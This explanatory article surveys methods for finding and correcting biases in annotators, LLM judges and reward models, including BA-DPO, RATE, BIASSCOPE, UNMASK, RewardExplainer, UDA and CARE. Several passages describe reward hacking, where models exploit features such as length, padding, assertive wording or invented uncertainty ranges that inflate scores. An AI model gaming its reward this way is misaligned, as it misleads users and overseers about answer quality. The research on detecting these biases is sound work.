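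Experts and crowd workers can judge the same reply quite differently. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48% of conversations where experts considered the reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. That figure includes conversations where only one worker disagreed with the experts, but labels from a single crowd worker would sometimes have rewarded the behaviour that experts wanted to discourage.

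Experts aren't automatically the right standard either. In the invented example, users picked the longer answer in eight more pairs than experts did. The users may have missed errors in those answers, or they may have needed explanations that experts could do without.

### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

Hiring more annotators reduces random disagreement but not a preference they all have, as with panels of judges. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a stronger result: votes alone can't even show how large the shared preference is. In their model, annotator $k$ compares a long answer with a short one as follows:

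$$\operatorname{logit}(p_k) = (r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}}) + \theta_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the annotator prefers the long answer, the difference in brackets is the difference in quality, and $\theta_k$ is the annotator's bias towards long answers. Suppose one annotator prefers the long answer 77% of the time and another 65%, which gives log-odds of 1.2 and 0.6. Many explanations fit equally well:

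| Quality difference | First annotator's bias | Second annotator's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | −0.6 |

Collecting a million more votes would make the 77% and 65% estimates more precise, but it wouldn't rule out any row. We can tell from the votes that the first annotator's bias is 0.6 higher than the second's, but not what their average bias is.

A designer therefore has to set the average some other way. BA-DPO is a version of DPO that estimates annotators' biases along with the policy. By default, it keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model's answers. The designer can instead set a target, such as having the feature in half of the answers. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice "a normative decision".

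One test of BA-DPO used simulated annotators who favoured answers signed with certain names. Ordinary DPO raised the share of answers with a favoured kind of name from about half to 96%, and BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that increase. With 227 real annotators, BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening that DPO causes, with no loss in judged quality. All of the increase in the simulation was unwarranted, because the researchers had planted the bias, but nobody knows how much of the lengthening with real annotators was unwarranted.

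## Can biases be found that nobody listed in advance?

BA-DPO requires a designer to name the feature that annotators may overvalue, and most of the other corrections have the same limit. Fitting the size of a correction to data doesn't help with a bias that nobody has named. Shinoda and colleagues chose their five style features because earlier work or their own experiments had shown that models exploit them. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses preference data to edit the last layer of a reward model, but only for attributes defined beforehand, such as length, confidence and sycophancy.

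Lists of known biases are probably incomplete. Developers had been correcting reward models for years before Fein and colleagues reported that strong ones also favour particular models' writing styles and particular answer positions. CaLLM can correct groups of cases that nobody named, but its users don't learn what the cases in each group have in common.

Researchers now use several automated searches to look for unlisted biases. A language model suggests possible biases, and the researchers then test whether each one affects the decisions of the judge or reward model. The test is needed because a feature can correlate with high scores without causing them.

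### Rewriting an answer twice

To test whether a feature changes an answer's score, a researcher would ideally compare two answers that differ only in that feature. A language model can write the second version, but it usually changes other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewriting twice, as Bharadwaj and colleagues also did. The model rewrites the answer to change the feature, then rewrites the result to change it back. The researcher compares these two rewrites because both contain side effects of rewriting.

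They tested the method on a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words in the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening and nothing else. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. For one review, the reward model gave these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
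| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten back | Yes | No | −5.6 |

A comparison of the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel costs 2 points. The two rewrites have the same score, which gives the right answer of zero. For an answer that has the feature, the estimated effect is

$$R(y_{\text{back}}) - R(y_{\text{without}})$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. If the original lacks the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, and the subtraction again takes the version without the feature from the version with it. RATE averages these differences over many answers.

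The unwanted changes cancel only if the rewriter makes the same kinds of changes whichever way it rewrites, and if those changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Fixing typos probably meets the first condition. Lengthening an answer may not, because a model may add facts when asked for a longer version and drop them when asked for a shorter one. The difference in score between the two rewrites would then include the value of those facts.

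On several leading reward models, simple comparisons of longer and shorter answers gave much larger length effects than RATE did. One of these models was developed from another in an attempt to remove several biases, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the changes reduced the length effect less than the simple comparison suggested, and may have made the model penalize complex answers.

### Asking a model to name a judge's biases

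Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, look for biases in a judge's mistakes. They start with seven known biases and a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The search then repeats these steps up to four times:

1. A larger "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites each worse answer to add a randomly chosen bias from the list.
2. The judge compares the answers and explains its verdicts. Where it picked the worse answer, it has to explain its reasoning further, which tends to bring out more errors.
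3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases it sees in them and merges duplicates.
4. The teacher adds each new candidate to the worse answers in JudgeBench, a separate test with objectively correct answers. If the judge's error rate goes up, the candidate joins the list.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. These include preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match the source text word for word. Adding the biases raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average.

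The test in the last step is lenient because any increase counts. A rewrite with no real effect will flip some verdicts in each direction, so about half of such rewrites would pass by chance. If they flipped a fifth of JudgeBench's 620 verdicts at random, those that passed would show an average increase of about 1.4 points. Chance therefore can't explain the whole 6.9-point increase, but many individual entries on the lists may be spurious. Lai and colleagues also didn't rewrite the answers back, so some of the increase could come from the teacher polishing the answers.

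Length could also explain why the added biases mislead judges. On RewardBench, the biases raised one Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but they also made the worse answers about a third longer. When the researchers cut these answers back to roughly their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. They conclude that length isn't the main cause, because some of the increase remained, while answers rewritten only to be longer caused no increase after the same cut. But the cut removed most of the increase. Cutting an answer short also damages it, so this check can't separate the effect of length from that of the missing text.

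The designer still supplies the starting list, the answer key and the teacher. The number of biases found depends heavily on the teacher. For the same Llama judge, Qwen2.5-72B found 29 biases, GPT-OSS-120B found 19 and GPT-OSS-20B found 9. The search also only adds features to worse answers and counts the extra errors, so it would miss a judge that unfairly penalizes padding in good answers.

The researchers also used ten of the biases, all found in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to build a harder benchmark. GPT-4o got 74.7% of the benchmark's pairs wrong, so biases found in a small model can mislead a much larger one. This error rate is weak evidence of how often that happens with ordinary answers, because the benchmark includes only pairs that another strong model had judged wrongly in both orders.

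### Writing each candidate as a program

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) requires every candidate pattern to be a short program that returns true or false for a text, such as "contains the word *never*". A language model proposes these programs after reading examples without their labels. The method keeps a pattern only if statistical tests link it to a particular label and the link also appears in a second part of the data. Finally, a language model edits the pattern out of real examples, and the researchers measure how much the prediction changes.

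The full procedure was run on text classifiers, which sort texts into categories, and not on judges or reward models. For the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the search kept ten patterns. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern was very strongly linked to a label (an odds ratio of 10), yet neither model used it. For film reviews, the search found many words linked to positive or negative labels, but removing them while preserving the review's meaning had no significant effect. A list based on correlations alone would have included both the unused pattern and these words.

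Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the proposal and statistical steps to RewardBench2. They found that length, formatting and the language of refusals were linked to whether an answer was preferred or rejected. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and always belonged to the preferred answer, which may simply be because refusing is the right response to those questions. The analysis didn't test a reward model, so it shows patterns that a model could learn from the data but not whether any model has learned them.

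UNMASK needs no starting list of biases, but its designer limits the search to what a short program can detect. That excludes tone, topic and most of what people mean by style. Among questions about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates passed, and the researchers couldn't tell whether there were no biases to find or only ones their programs couldn't express. The edits often remove several patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper bound on the effect of any one pattern.

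### Training a model to explain the scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows candidate biases to be described in ordinary language. A small language model receives two answers, with the one the reward model scored higher marked, and suggests behaviours that could explain the difference. Another model tests a suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scored answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scored one, which should lower it. The researchers then train the small model to favour suggestions that pass both tests.

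Editing in both directions gives some of the same protection as rewriting back, because if the editing model improves every text it touches, the score will rise after both edits and the suggestion will fail. In tests on one reward model, 48.4% of the best explainer's suggestions passed after training, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's.

The method identified six potential biases from 50 answer pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. Some are close to familiar ones, such as padding and assertive wording. Others are more specific, such as repeating the user's details back to them, mentioning extra uses the user didn't ask about, or adding a precise uncertainty range to seem credible. Next, He and colleagues built training pairs in which the rejected answer had one of the biases. They compared training on these pairs with training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data.

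| Reward model and test | Before | Ordinary data | Pairs with discovered biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral, RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B, RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

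For FsfairX and RM-Mistral, ordinary data accounts for most of the gain on RewardHackBench, while the discovered biases account for most of it on JudgeBiasBench. Skywork had little to gain from either. Accuracy on JudgeBench, which measures general ability, changed by less than two points.

The designer still has influence here, though it is less visible. GPT-4o wrote the explainer's first training examples, and the training data included two collections built around known forms of reward hacking. GPT-5.5 helped classify which of the behaviours count as biases, which is a judgement about quality and can be wrong. For example, an uncertainty range is useful information unless the model invented it, in which case it is a trick.

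### Comparing judges with one another

A designer can also use disagreements between judges to find errors, without listing biases first. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that judges' biases differ and partly cancel, so the average of the judges' ratings is more reliable than any one judge's. Each judge rates the same models using Elo, a system from chess in which an unexpected win raises a rating more than an expected one. A small neural network adjusts how much each verdict affects the ratings. Its inputs describe the two answers being compared and the judge's own answer to the same question. It is trained to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average across all judges.

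On 100 new questions, UDA reduced the spread between ten judges' ratings by 63.4%, and their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. However, the plain average of the uncorrected ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so anyone with access to all ten judges would have done better without the network. Removing the inputs about the judge's own answer made the judges agree with each other even more, but lowered their correlation with human ratings to 0.510, below the uncorrected 0.651.

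A simplified version of UDA, which Zhang and colleagues use to explain why it should work, replaces each judge's bias $\epsilon_k$ with a mixture of that bias and the average bias $\bar\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon_k^{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\epsilon_k + (1-\alpha)\,\bar\epsilon$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and three judges rate a model that writes long answers. The table shows how far each rating is from the true one.

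| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different biases, before | −30 | +10 | +20 | 0 |
| Different biases, after | −15 | +5 | +10 | 0 |
| Shared bias, before | +10 | +20 | +30 | +20 |
| Shared bias, after | +15 | +20 | +25 | +20 |

In both cases the differences between the judges are halved. Every judge improves when the judges have different biases, but when they share a bias, the average stays 20 points too high and the best judge gets worse. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA may reinforce a bias that most judges share.

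*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from the biases that judges share. It assumes that several hidden factors each affect many judges, and that one of these is quality while the others are confounders, such as wordiness. Using the correlations between judges' scores, CARE separates direct links between particular judges from the influence of the hidden factors, and estimates how strongly each factor affects each judge. By default, it treats the factor responsible for the most shared variation as quality. If that seems doubtful, the designer can instead use a few human ratings to identify the quality factor, or pick the factor that affects all judges about equally.

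With 11 to 20 small judges, CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets where judges gave scores. Its largest improvement over majority voting was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback, but plain averaging achieved most of that, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than averaging's. One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of six classification and preference datasets, but neither version was reliably better than the other. On one dataset they scored 54.3% and 69.5%, while averaging scored 63.4%, so a designer without labels might have chosen the version that did worse than averaging.

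CARE also gives some idea of what the confounders are. On a set of peer reviews, one confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with length, although nobody had specified length in advance.

CARE can't separate quality from a bias when both affect all judges in the same way. Suppose a short answer deserves a 7 and a long one a 6, and every judge adds 2 points for length. The judges then agree on about 7 for the short answer and 8 for the long one. If the same happens across the dataset, CARE finds a single factor, the sum of quality and the length bonus, and treats it as quality. As with the human votes in Ferrara and colleagues' model, agreement can't show how large a shared bias is. When judges react to length by different amounts, CARE may be able to separate the factors, but if length explains more of the shared variation than quality does, the default rule will pick length as the quality factor.

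### Checking the designer's assumptions

One useful check is to hold out a bias, for example by fitting a correction for length and position and then testing it on invented citations. Suppose that adding an invented citation to wrong answers raises their win rate from 12% to 20% before the correction. If the increase is still 8 points afterwards, the correction works only for the biases on its list. If it is 15 points, the correction has made the citation bias worse. The held-out bias has to stay out of every stage, including the choice of settings and any training data for a model that proposes biases. It should also be largely unrelated to the listed biases, since a length correction, for instance, will also change a bias toward lists and headings. The designer still has to think of the held-out bias, so a stronger check is for someone else to run an automated search for biases after the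 correction is final. If the corrected scores will be used to train a policy, the check must also include answers from that policy.

The test set should also include cases where the feature is merited. For length, that means pairs in which the longer answer is better because it contains a necessary step or warning, alongside pairs in which it is merely padded. The accuracies in this invented example show why both are needed:

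| | Longer answer is better | Shorter answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90% | 50% |
| Good correction | 85% | 80% |
| Overcorrection | 50% | 90% |

A designer who tested only on padded answers would choose the overcorrection. Lai and colleagues' harder benchmark has the same problem, because they added biases only to the worse answers.

Finally, designers can vary who labels the answers and who lists the features. To test the choice of labellers, two groups, such as patients and clinicians, label the same answer pairs, and the designer fits a separate correction to each group's labels. If the two corrections lead to different verdicts on 20% of new pairs, but corrections fitted to two random halves of one group's labels differ on only 5%, the choice of labellers matters. To test the feature list, two teams, or two models that propose features, draw up lists independently,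 and each tests the other's correction on the biases from its own list.
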